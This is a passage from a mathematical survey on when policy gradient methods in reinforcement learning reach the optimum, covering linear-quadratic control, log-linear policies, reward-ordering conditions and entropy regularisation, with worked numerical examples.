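Suppose the bracket is at most $c$ times $G(\theta)$, the largest first-order improvement available within the class. Both objectives have the same $G(\theta)$ because they share a gradient, so the full problem satisfies gradient domination with constant $\kappa c/(1-\gamma)$. (The published theorem inverts the fraction, but its proof gives this version.) A convex one-step objective has $c=1$. If it is strongly convex, the squared gradient bounds the gap, and gradient descent on a smooth unconstrained problem converges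 at a linear rate.

The constant $\kappa$ is never larger than the distribution mismatch coefficient and can be much smaller, because it depends only on the cost functions that policies in the class can produce.

### Classes that are nearly closed

Few large classes are exactly closed. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount, over all policies in the class, by which the best one-step reply in the class falls short of the greedy reply. The same argument then shows that every stationary point satisfies

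$$C(\theta)-C^*\le\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

provided that the one-step objective still has no bad stationary points.

One application is state aggregation, which groups states and uses the same action probabilities for every state in a group. The one-step objective is linear in those probabilities, so closure is the only condition that can fail. If the states in each group always share a best action, $\varepsilon$ is zero.

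The two-state example aggregates both states into a single group, which works poorly because the states often have different best actions. The largest shortfall in the class is about 3.4, at $t=0.325$. With the mismatch coefficient of 2.2 in place of $\kappa$, the bound is 37, which is useless because no policy costs more than 10. But the proof uses only the shortfall at the stationary point. At always-left this is 0.48, so the bound becomes 5.28, reasonably close to the true gap of 4.2.

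### Linear-quadratic control

The best-known positive result for a restricted class is for the linear-quadratic regulator. The state $s$ and action $a$ are vectors, the next state is $As+Ba$ for fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, and each step incurs a penalty of $s^\top Ws+a^\top Ra$, where $W$ and $R$ are positive definite. An engineer might use this model to keep a drone level without wasting power. The policies are the linear rules $a=\theta s$, where $\theta$ is a matrix. This class is a tiny fraction of all functions from states to actions, but it contains an optimal policy.

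The cost is not convex in $\theta$. Suppose that the state has two coordinates and the action simply becomes the next state ($A=0$, $B=I$), with $W=R=I$, $\gamma=0.9$ and independent starting coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. Consider

$$\theta_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\theta_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\10&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each of these policies multiplies one coordinate by 10, moves it to the other position, and brings the state to zero a step later, for an expected cost of 192. Their average swaps the coordinates and multiplies the state by 5 at every step, so its cost is infinite.

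Even so, both of Bhandari and Russo's conditions hold. If a linear policy has finite cost, that cost is quadratic in the starting state, $J_\theta(s)=s^\top K_\theta s$ for some matrix $K_\theta$. The one-step cost is then

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=a^\top Ra+s^\top Ws+\gamma\,(As+Ba)^\top K_\theta(As+Ba),$$

a convex quadratic in $a$. Setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation for the greedy reply:

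$$(R+\gamma B^\top K_\theta B)\,a=-\gamma B^\top K_\theta A\,s.$$

The matrix on the left is invertible because $R$ is positive definite, so the solution is another linear policy, $a=\bar\theta s$ for some matrix $\bar\theta$, and the class is closed. Substituting $a=\bar\theta s$ into $Q_\theta$ also shows that the one-step objective is a convex quadratic in $\bar\theta$, so no linear policy with finite cost is a suboptimal stationary point. In the example, the greedy reply to every such policy is $\bar\theta=0$, which is optimal and has cost 2. The cost at a fraction $x$ of the way along the straight line from 0 to $\theta_1$ is $2+190x^2$, so it decreases steadily from $\theta_1$ to the optimum.

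Fazel and colleagues proved global convergence for this problem in 2018 by manipulating formulas specific to linear systems. The newer argument is shorter and explains why the result holds, but it gives less information about the rate of convergence. The cost goes to infinity at the edge of the set of stable policies, so no single smoothness constant covers the whole set. Gradient descent has to start from a policy with finite cost and take steps small enough to keep lowering the cost. Bhandari and Russo expect a linear rate to follow but don't prove one.

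The problem also shows the advantage of $\kappa$. For policies with finite cost, they bound it by

$$\kappa\le\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\|A+B\theta^*\|^2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the starting states, $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ denote its largest and smallest eigenvalues, and $\theta^*$ is optimal. In the example this gives 0.1. The mismatch coefficient is infinite if the starting states have a normal distribution, because the optimal policy spends 90% of its discounted time at exactly zero, a point with starting probability zero. A quadratic cost function has the same coefficients everywhere, so training only has to sample every direction of the state space, not every state.

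In *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization*, Kang and You (2026) extend this approach to systems that must follow a moving target. The best response to deviations doesn't depend on the target's path, so they train on fixed targets, one for each coordinate of the state, and add up the costs. Their algorithm for previously collected data converges linearly. The online version converges to within an error that shrinks as the signal-to-noise ratio increases.

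### Controllers that see only part of the state

These results assume that the controller sees the whole state. Suppose that two controllers each see one coordinate and each set one input:

$$s_1'=1.4\,s_1-2\,s_2+k_1s_1,\qquad s_2'=s_1+k_2s_2.$$

Primes mark the next state, and the costs, discount factor and starting states are as before. The class is no longer closed, because under the greedy policy each controller would generally respond to both coordinates.

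The policies with finite cost now form two separate regions. The determinant of the matrix that takes one state to the next is $(1.4+k_1)k_2+2$. The discounted cost is finite only if this determinant lies between −1.11 and 1.11, so $1.4+k_1$ and $k_2$ must have opposite signs. A continuous path from one sign pattern to the other must pass through a point where one of these factors is zero. The determinant there is 2 and the cost is infinite, so gradient descent with small steps can't move between the regions.

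The starting region affects how good the final policy can be. The policy $k_1=0$, $k_2=-1.4$ has a cost of about 17. Its mirror image in the other region, $k_1=-2.8$, $k_2=1.4$, moves the state by the same distances but has a cost of about 67, because the first controller must apply much larger inputs. Every policy in the second region has a higher cost than its mirror image in the first, so the best policy a search can find in the second region is worse than the best one overall.

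Bad stationary points also occur in finite problems with partial observation. In an example from DeWeese and Qu, two agents each see only their own state, 0 or 1, and choose their next one. Each step costs −3 if both choose 0 and −10 if both choose 1, and each agent that switches adds 5 to the cost. With $\gamma=0.9$, always choosing 0 has a total cost of −24.2, while always choosing 1 has a lower total of −95.8. But if both agents move from 0 to 1 for one step and then return, the total is 12 higher than if they had stayed. Following any of the 16 joint deterministic policies for one step and then returning to always-0 does not lower the cost, averaged over the states that always-0 visits, so always-0 is stationary. Training can start in any of the four joint states, which would rule out such a bad stationary point if each agent saw the whole state.

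### Optimal stopping and inventory control

In optimal stopping, an agent sees a series of random offers and can accept one. The distribution of offers depends on a market condition, which changes over time. Each policy in the class sets one threshold per condition and accepts any offer above the threshold for the current condition. The class is closed under policy improvement because the greedy policy accepts an offer exactly when it exceeds the expected value of continuing, so it is also a threshold policy.

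Raising the threshold slightly rejects offers near it, which helps exactly when the threshold is below the continuation value. The slope of the one-step objective therefore always points towards the best threshold. Bhandari and Russo prove that the one-step problem is gradient dominated, with a constant equal to the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability density of an offer. If the starting conditions follow their long-run distribution, $\kappa$ is at most 1.

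In inventory control over a fixed number of periods, a seller orders enough stock each period to reach a target level and pays for ordering, leftover stock and unmet demand. The policy has a separate target for each period. For finite-horizon problems like this one, with separate parameters for each step, Bhandari and Russo replace closure with the weaker condition that the policy class contains an optimal policy. The one-step objective then has to be free of suboptimal stationary points only when it is computed with the optimal future costs. In the inventory problem, these costs are convex in the order quantity.

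The proof works backwards from the last step. No decisions follow that step, so a policy at a stationary point must be optimal there. Future costs are then optimal at the step before, so the policy must be optimal there too, and so on back to the first step. This argument needs a coverage condition that the theorem's statement omits. Any state that some policy in the class can reach at a given step must also be a possible starting state at that step. Otherwise, the policy might act badly in a later state that it never visits, and a good action leading to that state would have a misleadingly high cost.

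In a 20-step version of the two-state problem, the agent incurs an extra cost of 5 if it ends on the left. With one probability for all 20 steps, the slope of the cost at always-left is about 7.6, and the trap remains. With a separate probability for each step, going right in the last step lowers the cost by 3 from the left state and by 6 from the right, so the probability of going right in that step must be 1 at any stationary point. Given that, going right in the step before lowers the cost by 0.6 from the left and 3.6 from the right, and the same is true of every earlier step. Always-right is therefore the only stationary policy.

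The example depends on the charge. Without it, the best action in the last step is to stay put in either state, which a single probability for both states can't express. A policy class contains an optimal policy only if one of its policies acts optimally from every state at every step.

### Gradient domination as an assumption

Outside such structured problems, closure is implausible unless the class is nearly complete, as Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, point out. They assume gradient domination directly. For a policy class $\Pi$ and every $\pi$ in it,

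$$C(\pi)-\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}C(\pi')\le K\max_{\tilde\pi\in\Pi}\langle\nabla C(\pi),\pi-\tilde\pi\rangle+\varepsilon.$$

The gradient here is with respect to the action probabilities, and the comparison is with the best policy in the class. Every class satisfies the inequality if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so how much it guarantees depends entirely on the constants. In the two-state trap, the gradient term is zero at the always-left policy, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 4.2.

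Closure, in the approximate form common in this literature, implies the inequality, but the inequality can hold without closure. Sherman and colleagues demonstrate this with a process in which the agent moves from a central state to one of two side states and back, using actions $u$ and $b$. Action $u$ leads to the first side state, where choosing $u$ again costs 1. Action $b$ leads to the second, where choosing $b$ again costs 1. The policy must use the same probability $\alpha$ of choosing $u$ in all three states. From the centre, with $\gamma=0.9$, its cost is

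$$4.74\,\big(\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2\big).$$

The cost is convex in $\alpha$, so gradient descent finds the minimum of 2.37 at $\alpha=\tfrac12$. Greedy policies alternate between the actions and aren't in the class, so closure fails. Earlier bounds based on closure allow a final error more than ten times the highest possible cost in this example.

Sherman and colleagues use policy mirror descent restricted to the policy class. Each update minimises the one-step objective plus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, with both terms weighted by how often the current policy visits each state. Earlier proofs treated each state separately, which works only if the class can make nearly the ideal update in every state. Their proof instead treats the update as a single step on the whole objective and uses the same weights to measure distances between policies. With these weights, neither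 the diameter of the policy class nor the bound grows with the number of states.

After $T$ updates, the gap to the best policy in the class is of order $T^{-2/3}$ with a squared Euclidean penalty, or $T^{-2/7}$ with an entropy-based one, plus terms for $\varepsilon$ and for estimation errors. The theorem requires some random exploration in every state and a class that is convex as a set of policies. Neural network classes are usually not convex in this sense.

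I find the inequality more useful for organising results than for predicting them. It assumes that there are no bad stationary points, which we can prove from closure. To check the inequality, we would often have to understand the whole landscape. Sherman and colleagues say that it combines an assumption about exploration with one about optimisation, and they leave open how far either can be relaxed.

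### Holding a policy for several steps

DeWeese and Qu change the objective instead. The ordinary gradient at always-left doesn't reflect the benefit of going right twice in a row, because drawing each action independently makes two such moves too rare to affect the slope. They treat a stochastic policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies. The agent draws one, follows it for $k$ steps, then draws again. If it draws always-right with probability $t$, a run of $k$ moves to the right has probability at least $t$, so it contributes to the slope.

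In the two-state example, following always-right for $k$ steps from the left state and then reverting to always-left costs $2+6\times0.8^k$, compared with 5 for following always-left throughout. From the right state, the costs are $6\times0.8^k$ and 6. The slope at always-left is 1.1 with $k=2$ and −1.1 with $k=3$, so always-left is no longer a trap at three steps. Three steps also remove the trap in the example with two agents who must agree on a number.

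Increasing $k$ doesn't always bring gradual improvement. In one of DeWeese and Qu's examples, a fully observed agent always starts in the middle of a row of seven states and has to cross two costly ones to reach the best state. Compared with keeping to the bad policy, deviating toward the best state costs 1.3 more on average at $k=1$ and 4.2 more at $k=5$, but 5.1 less at $k=6$.

Their general guarantee covers zero-gradient points and local minima on the boundary. At any of these, the expected cost of a deterministic policy drawn from the learned distribution exceeds that of the best deterministic policy in the class by at most

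$$\frac{8\gamma^kg_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest absolute cost of a step. Projected gradient descent reaches this level plus an error of order $1/T$ after $T$ steps, if the objective is smooth. The mismatch coefficient drops out because, for large $k$, almost all the discounted weight is on the first block of $k$ steps, which starts from $\mu$ itself. The derivative in the direction of the best deterministic policy is then nearly the difference in cost between the two policies.

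The bound is conservative. For the two agents, it rules out the always-0 trap only when $k$ is at least 23. With costs of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound doesn't fall to 1 until $k$ is about 670, several times the effective horizon of 100. With $k$ that large, the method nearly evaluates each deterministic policy in full, and the objective is almost linear in the probabilities of drawing those policies.

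That list of policies can be very long. The theorem for projected gradient descent uses one parameter for each deterministic policy, and its assumption allows every distribution over them. State aggregation with ten groups and four actions gives about a million policies, and with twenty groups about a trillion. In a deterministic environment, evaluating one reply from one state takes a $k$-step simulation and an estimate of the cost after those steps. If transitions are random, it takes many simulations. DeWeese and Qu mention that planning under partial observation is intractable in general. Their result doesn't remove this difficulty, since it rules out bad stationary points over a space that can still be exponentially large.

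The comparison with deterministic policies is also a limitation, because an agent that can't tell states apart may do better by acting randomly. In Sherman and colleagues' three-state example, both deterministic policies have a cost of 4.74 starting from the centre state, so the guarantee holds trivially for any distribution over them. The ordinary policy gradient finds the policy that chooses each action with equal probability, which has half that cost.

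## Log-linear policies: approximation error against reward ordering

The scores $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ of a log-linear policy are linear in $d$ fixed features, so with fewer features than state-action pairs, the policy can't represent most sets of scores. For the natural policy gradient, a theorem roughly relates performance to how closely the features fit the action values. But a poor fit does not always hurt performance, and even an exact fit does not guarantee that plain softmax ascent will do well.

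### The standard bound for the natural gradient

Agarwal and colleagues analyse a version of the natural gradient that uses regression. Each step finds the weights $w$ that give the best least-squares fit of $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ to the current policy's action values, over the states and actions that the policy visits, and then adds $\eta w$ to $\theta$. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, this is the tabular natural gradient.

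Let $\pi^*$ be any policy we want to compete with, inside or outside the class. With a suitable step size, the best of the first $T$ policies satisfies, on average,

$$V^{\pi^*}(\rho)-V^{\text{best}}(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{BW}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log n_A}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{4n_A\,\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}+\frac{\sqrt{4n_A\,\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first term is the optimisation error, which decreases with more steps. $B$ is the largest Euclidean norm of a feature vector, and $W$ is an upper bound on the Euclidean norm of $w$.

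The second term is the estimation error. The agent fits $w$ to a finite number of samples, and $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the extra squared error this causes compared with the best possible $w$. The factor $\kappa$ measures how much larger the average square of a linear function can be in the states that $\pi^*$ visits than under $\nu$, the distribution of state-action pairs from which training starts. Agarwal and colleagues show that there is always a $\nu$ for which $\kappa$ is at most $d$, the number of features, and that we can construct it from the features alone, using at most $d^2$ pairs. This limit does not depend on the number of states, but training must be able to start from the chosen pairs.

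The third term is the approximation error. $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the squared error that remains even with the best $w$, measured in the states that $\pi^*$ visits, with actions drawn uniformly. Taking more steps or samples does not make this term vanish. If we know only the error $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ under the current policy's own visits, we have to replace $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ with $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}/(1-\gamma)$ times a distribution mismatch coefficient.

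The bound is useful only when the approximation error is very small. Suppose there are two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, and the features fit action values between 0 and 10 with a typical error of 0.1. The third term is then 2.8, so an error of 1% of the range allows a loss of up to 28% of it. If we know only $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ and the mismatch coefficient is 10, the term rises to 28, which exceeds the whole range and makes the bound useless. The estimation error also shrinks slowly, at a rate of $N^{-1/4}$ for $N$ samples per step under the general assumptions, so reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-6}$ samples in total.

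With imperfect features, this bound can't guarantee convergence to the optimum. It also doesn't apply to plain softmax ascent, which uses no regression.

### Many traps with a single state

Log-linear policies can have bad local maxima even when there is only one state and the agent knows every reward. Suppose three actions have a single feature, equal to −1, 0 and 1, and rewards of 0.8, 0 and 1. A large positive $\theta$ selects the action with reward 1, and a large negative $\theta$ selects the action with reward 0.8. Gradient ascent with small steps converges to the action with reward 0.8 whenever $\theta$ starts below −0.33, because increasing $\theta$ from there would first move probability to the action with reward 0 and lower the expected reward.

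Adding features can create many more suboptimal local maxima. Suppose there are ten features, with an action at each of the 1,024 corners of a ten-dimensional cube and another at the midpoint of each of its 5,120 edges. The corner actions have rewards between ½ and 1, and the edge actions have zero reward. Every corner then attracts gradient ascent from nearby directions once the parameters are large enough, though only one corner is the best. Minmin Chen and three co-authors proved in 2019 that the number of suboptimal local maxima can be exponential in the worst case. In *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2023) start from that theorem and ask which features avoid the problem.

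### Three examples with nearly equal errors

Each example has four actions, with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6, and each action has a two-dimensional feature vector. The examples use the same four vectors but assign them to the actions in different orders.

| | Features, from best action to worst | Approximation error | Projected rewards | Natural gradient | Softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.23 | (4.4, −0.8, −2.2, 1.6) | Succeeds | Succeeds |
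| Example 2 | (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (2, 0) | 14.32 | (4, −2, −1, 2) | Succeeds | Can fail |
| Example 3 | (−1, 0), (0, −2), (0, 1), (2, 0) | 14.56 | (−0.6, 3.6, −1.8, 1.2) | Fails | Succeeds |

The projected rewards are the least-squares fit to the true rewards, and the approximation error is the distance between the two. In Example 1 the matrix of features has orthogonal columns of squared length 5, so the fitted weights are the features' products with the rewards divided by 5:

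$$w=\tfrac15\,(-8+12,\ -18+7)=(0.8,\,-2.2).$$

Multiplying $w$ by each action's features gives the projected rewards in the table.

The errors here exceed 14, although no policy can be more than 3 below the optimum. For a one-step problem with uniform $\nu$, the approximation term of the standard bound is 28 in Example 1, where the natural gradient converges to the best action. The term is almost the same in Example 3, where the natural gradient converges to the second-best action, so it does not indicate whether the method will reach the best one.

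Softmax ascent was also slower than the natural gradient on Example 1, where Mei and colleagues ran softmax ascent for 8.5 million steps and the natural gradient for 85, from the same start and with the same step size. The softmax run passed through plateaus where it almost always picked the action worth 6, then 7, then 8, before it reached the action worth 9.

### An exact condition for the natural gradient

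With one state, the natural gradient in these examples adds the same vector to the scores at every step: $\eta$ times the projected rewards $\hat r$. The action with the largest projected reward therefore wins in the end, whatever the starting point. Mei and colleagues' theorem follows directly. The natural gradient converges to the best action from every start if and only if

$$\hat r(a^*)>\hat r(a)\quad\text{for every other action } a,$$

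and the gap then shrinks exponentially. The order of the remaining actions is irrelevant. In Example 1 the fit puts the worst action second, without any consequence for the limit. (One passage of the paper assigns the failure to Example 2, but the projected rewards and the paper's own plots put it in Example 3.)

A tie between the projected rewards of the two best actions can prevent convergence to the best action. In a fourth example, the projected rewards are (1, 1, −1, −1), so the ratio between the probabilities of the two best actions never changes. Mei and colleagues start with the second-best action about 400 times as likely as the best, and the average reward converges to 8.002 rather than 9.

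These examples are weaker evidence against approximation error than they appear. The features can't represent a constant, so almost all of the error comes from failing to fit the average reward of 7.5. Subtracting 7.5 from every reward doesn't change the decision problem or affect softmax ascent. But the approximation errors fall to 0.32, 1.58 and 0.71, which are no longer nearly equal, and the projected rewards in Example 3 become (0.9, 0.6, −0.3, −1.8). The natural gradient then succeeds on all three examples.

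The regression also gives all four actions equal weight. The original natural gradient, which uses the Fisher information matrix, weights each action by its current probability. It fits advantages, so adding a constant to the rewards makes no difference. By our calculation, this version succeeds on Examples 1 and 3 from every start but fails on Example 2 from some starts. At $\theta=(-1,4)$ in Example 2, the best action has a probability of about six in a million, so it has almost no effect on the regression, which fits the other three. The resulting weights, about $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac43)$, raise the second-best action's score the most and lower the best action's, so the best action becomes even less likely.

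That is the same pattern of success and failure as for softmax ascent. Mei and colleagues conclude that the two methods need different conditions on the features. This is true for the unweighted regression, but I wouldn't extend the conclusion to the Fisher version based on these examples.

### Reward ordering and the covariance argument

Softmax ascent doesn't use a fit to the rewards, so it needs a different condition. Mei and colleagues noticed that in Examples 1 and 3 some linear function of the features ranks the actions in order of reward. In Example 1 the weights $(-1,-1)$ give scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and in Example 3 the weights $(-3,-1)$ give 3, 2, −1 and −6. No weights give the correct order in Example 2. Ranking the first action above the second requires $w_2<0$, and ranking the third above the fourth requires $w_1<0$, but then the third action's score, $-w_1$, is positive and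 the second's, $w_2$, is negative, so those two are in the wrong order.

The ranking matters because of a formula for the gradient. For any weights $w$, the slope of the expected reward in the direction $w$ is the covariance, under the current policy, between the scores $w\cdot\phi$ and the rewards:

$$w\cdot\nabla V(\theta)=\sum_{i<j}\pi(i)\,\pi(j)\,\big(w\cdot\phi_i-w\cdot\phi_j\big)\big(r_i-r_j\big).$$

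If $w$ ranks the actions in the same order as the rewards do, the two brackets always have the same sign and the sum is positive. The gradient is therefore never zero at finite parameters, even if the scores are poor approximations of the reward values. With small steps, the expected reward keeps rising and the gradient tends to zero, so the policy must approach one that always picks the same action.

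The covariance argument doesn't identify that action, and it can be the wrong one even when the rewards are exactly linear in the features. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions:

$$\phi_1=(0,-2),\quad \phi_2=(-10,4),\quad \phi_3=(0,1),\qquad r=(4,\,2,\,-2).$$

The weights $(-1,-2)$ reproduce these rewards exactly. The initial probabilities are in the ratio $\tfrac14:16{,}384:2$, so the policy almost always picks the second action, and most of its other choices are the third. Gradient ascent shifts probability from the third action to the second by moving $\theta$ along $\phi_2-\phi_3=(-10,3)$. This raises the second action's score by 112 and the third's by 3, but lowers the best action's by 6. The best action therefore becomes rarer even relative to the third, which is the worst, and the average reward never exceeds 2. The unweighted natural gradient, whose projected rewards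 are now exact, would make the best action the most likely within six steps of size 1.

This example settled an open question by showing that softmax ascent can fail to converge even when the rewards are exactly linear. In terms of Bhandari and Russo's conditions, the obstacle is the one-step problem, which is the entire problem when there is only one state. Ascent on it can get stuck short of the optimum. Closure is not the obstacle, because the policy class can get arbitrarily close to the greedy policy.

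### A correction to the softmax theorem

When Mei and colleagues presented this work in 2023, they stated that softmax ascent converges from every start under two conditions: some $w$ preserves the order of the rewards, and $\phi_i\cdot\phi_i>\phi_i\cdot\phi_j$ for every pair of different actions. The second condition, which they call non-domination, excludes the example with linear rewards. It doesn't exclude enough. Some of the same researchers later found a counterexample, which *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* reports:

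$$\phi_1=(0,-1),\quad\phi_2=(0.6,\,0.6),\quad\phi_3=(1,0),\qquad r=(1,\,0.5,\,0).$$

Both conditions hold, with $w=(-2,-1)$ for the ordering. But if $\theta$ starts far out in the direction $(1,1)$, the second action has most of the probability and the third has the next most. The gradient then points along $\phi_2-\phi_3=(-0.4,\,0.6)$, which lowers the best action's score by 0.6 and the worst action's by only 0.4. This contradicts the original proof's conclusion that the best action's score must keep rising near such a policy.

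The repair for three actions rules out this mechanism directly:

$$(\phi_2-\phi_3)\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_3)>0.$$

Softmax ascent with a small enough step size converges to the best action from every start if an order-preserving $w$ exists and if making the second action more likely at the expense of the third also makes the best action more likely relative to the third. If the product is negative, ascent fails from at least one start, even when the ordering condition holds.

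For any number of actions, the condition becomes

$$(\phi_i-\phi_j)\cdot(\phi_{a^*}-\phi_k)\ \ge\ 0$$

whenever action $i$ pays more than both $j$ and $k$, with strict inequality if $i$ is the best action or $j=k$. A shift of the parameters in favour of a better action over a worse one must never make the best action lose ground to an action worse than $i$. The tabular softmax satisfies this, since every action there has a feature of its own.

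The general condition implies the ordering condition. A weighted sum of the vectors $\phi_{a^*}-\phi_k$ over all $k$ gives an order-preserving $w$ if each vector's weight is much larger than the weights for better actions. With three actions and only the weaker inequality, ordering has to be a separate assumption. The paper shows this with features $(3,4)$, $(5,6)$ and $(1,2)$ for rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The best action's features lie exactly halfway between the other two, so its probability can never exceed one third. With these features, no algorithm can achieve an average reward above about 2.15.

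Example 1 meets the repaired condition, but Example 3 doesn't, because the product is −1 when $i=1$, $j=2$ and $k=3$. Softmax ascent still succeeds on Example 3 from every start. Suppose the policy approached the second action with an average reward just under 8. The best action's probability would then have to be smaller than the third action's plus twice the fourth's. The best action's own gradient term, which lowers it relative to the third action, would therefore be outweighed by the terms from the third and fourth actions, which raise it. The best action would gain on the third and fourth actions until the average reward passed 8, which contradicts the assumption. A similar argument rules out convergence to the third action.

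So the repaired condition is sufficient but not necessary. A particular run can also succeed without the ordering condition. Mei and colleagues ran softmax ascent on six actions whose features can't reproduce the reward ranking, and it found the best action, which has reward 9. The natural gradient entered the region where the best action dominates but then left it. It ends at the second action, which has reward 8, because that action has the highest projected reward in (1, 2, 1, −1, −2, −1).

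Checking whether an order-preserving $w$ exists is a linear program, which can be solved quickly even for many actions. But the program needs the true ranking of the rewards, which already identifies the best action, so an agent that is still learning can't use these conditions to predict whether its run will succeed. The conditions do help to explain why some features work, and they could guide the design of features for a family of similar problems.

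### When the agent samples rewards

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* proves that softmax policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 even when the agent observes only the noisy reward of the action it takes. The proof assumes the same general condition on the features as above, and that no two actions have the same mean reward.

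In the tabular case, an action's score drifts upwards exactly when its reward is above the policy's average, so we can track each action separately. With shared features, every sampled action changes every score, so the proof instead tracks the difference between the best action's score and each other action's score. It splits the change in this difference into an expected part and noise. The condition on the features makes the expected part positive where the proof needs it. The sum of the expected part grows in proportion to the total probability of the relevant actions over time, while the accumulated noise grows only like the square root of that total, up to a logarithm.

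The result has two versions. The first says that with a small enough step size $\eta$, the expected gap after $T$ draws is at most a constant divided by $T$, provided that the best action's smallest probability during the run isn't too close to zero on average. For Example 1 with noiseless rewards, the formula allows a step size of at most about $5\times10^{-13}$. Even from a uniform start, the bound then stays above 1 for the first $10^{17}$ draws. The second version allows any constant step size. Like its tabular counterpart, it gives an eventual rate but doesn't bound how long the agent may spend on plateaus first.

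### Entropy regularisation and many states

An entropy bonus removes the trap in the example with linear rewards. If the rewards are $w\cdot\phi$ and the bonus has temperature $\tau$, the gradient of the regularised objective in a one-state problem is

$$\tau\,F(\theta)\,\Big(\frac{w}{\tau}-\theta\Big),$$

where $F(\theta)$ is the Fisher information matrix. For those features the matrix is positive definite at any finite $\theta$, so every sufficiently small step brings $\theta$ closer to the point $w/\tau$. With $\tau=1$, ascent converges from any start to $\theta=(-1,-2)$. The policy there picks the best action 88% of the time and has an average reward of 3.75, compared with 2 in the trap. A perfect fit is enough after all, if we accept the bias that the bonus introduces.

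With several states the target moves. Chen and colleagues, who extended the linear rate to continuous states and actions, assume that some parameters $\theta_\pi$ represent each policy's regularised action values, divided by $\tau$, up to a term that depends only on the state. The exact gradient is then

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,\bar F(\theta)\,\big(\theta_\pi-\theta\big),$$

where $\bar F$ averages the Fisher matrix over the states the policy visits. Since $\theta_\pi$ changes as the policy changes, the distance to a fixed point needn't shrink. Chen and colleagues instead derive a gradient domination inequality in which the squared length of the gradient, times a factor $C(\theta)$, bounds the gap. As long as $C(\theta)$ stays bounded during training, the gap shrinks exponentially.

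The factor grows without bound as the Fisher matrix approaches singularity, which can happen when the policy becomes nearly deterministic. The tabular proof rules this out partly because the scores in each state have a constant sum, but a constant sum of shared parameters gives no information about any particular action.

Chen and colleagues instead use the entropy penalty as a barrier. If the penalty tends to infinity whenever the parameters do, it keeps the parameters bounded, and therefore $C(\theta)$ too. Whether the penalty grows this way depends on the features. A policy with very large parameters concentrates on the actions that maximise some linear combination of the features. The penalty measures how far the policy is from a reference distribution, such as the uniform one, so it tends to infinity if those actions have probability zero under the reference. Chen and colleagues require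 this for every combination. Sines and cosines of the action meet the requirement because no combination of them stays at its maximum over a range of actions.

The piecewise-linear hat functions don't qualify. With four of them on the interval from 0 to 1, one combination is flat across the middle third. The policy then approaches the uniform distribution on that third, and the penalty never exceeds $\log 3\approx1.1$ times the temperature.

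Features that are non-negative and sum to 1 need a separate theorem, because adding the same number to every parameter leaves the policy unchanged. They are natural in linear Markov decision processes, where they act as mixing weights for the distribution of the next state and every policy's action values are linear in them. Chen and colleagues require a growing penalty in every direction except the redundant one. This condition holds for Bernstein polynomials, a standard basis for approximating functions, and for certain features built from a softmax over reference points.

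The theorem never applies to a finite action set, because each action has positive probability under the reference distribution and so the penalty has a finite maximum. The theorem therefore complements the tabular one but does not include it as a special case.

The exponential rate may also be very slow. For example, with a single state, the features $\cos a$ and $\sin a$, costs between −1 and 1, $\tau=0.1$ and a uniform starting policy, the barrier argument limits the penalty to 20 before it is multiplied by $\tau$. The penalty grows only like half the logarithm of the parameters' length, so this bound still allows lengths of up to about $10^{17}$, where the Fisher matrix is almost singular. The parameters may stay much shorter in actual runs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

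### Ordering with more than one state

The ordering theorems are about bandits, and both papers leave general decision processes to future work. Chen and colleagues also say it is unclear how the conditions would apply there. The two-state trap shows why the most obvious extension fails.

The one-parameter policy in that example is log-linear, with a single feature equal to 1 for going right and 0 for going left. Going right has the higher optimal action value in both states, so the weight $w=1$ ranks the actions correctly in every state, but gradient descent can still end at the policy that always goes left.

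The gradient depends on the current policy's action values, which can rank the actions differently. Under the policy that always goes left, staying put is better in both states, and a single feature can't represent this ranking.

Suppose instead that for every policy $\pi$ there is some $w_\pi$ that ranks the actions in each state in the same order as $\pi$'s action values. The covariance argument then carries over. The slope in the direction $w_\pi$ is an average of nonnegative covariances over the states $\pi$ visits. If training can start in every state, the slope is zero only when all actions are equally good in every state, in which case $\pi$ is optimal. So there are no suboptimal stationary points at finite parameters.

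This condition is weaker than Chen and colleagues' assumption of an exact fit, because only the ranking has to be right. But it doesn't prove convergence. In a bandit the same $w$ works throughout training, whereas here $w_\pi$ can change with every step, so no fixed combination of the parameters is guaranteed to keep rising. The condition also doesn't rule out a drift towards a bad deterministic policy at infinity, which is how softmax ascent fails in the bandit examples.

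## Convergence proofs for neural-network policies

Training a log-linear policy adjusts only the weights on fixed features, whereas training a neural network also adjusts the features, which makes the network's scores nonlinear in the parameters. Gradient ascent can then stop for reasons unrelated to the decision problem.

### Stationary in the parameters but not in the function

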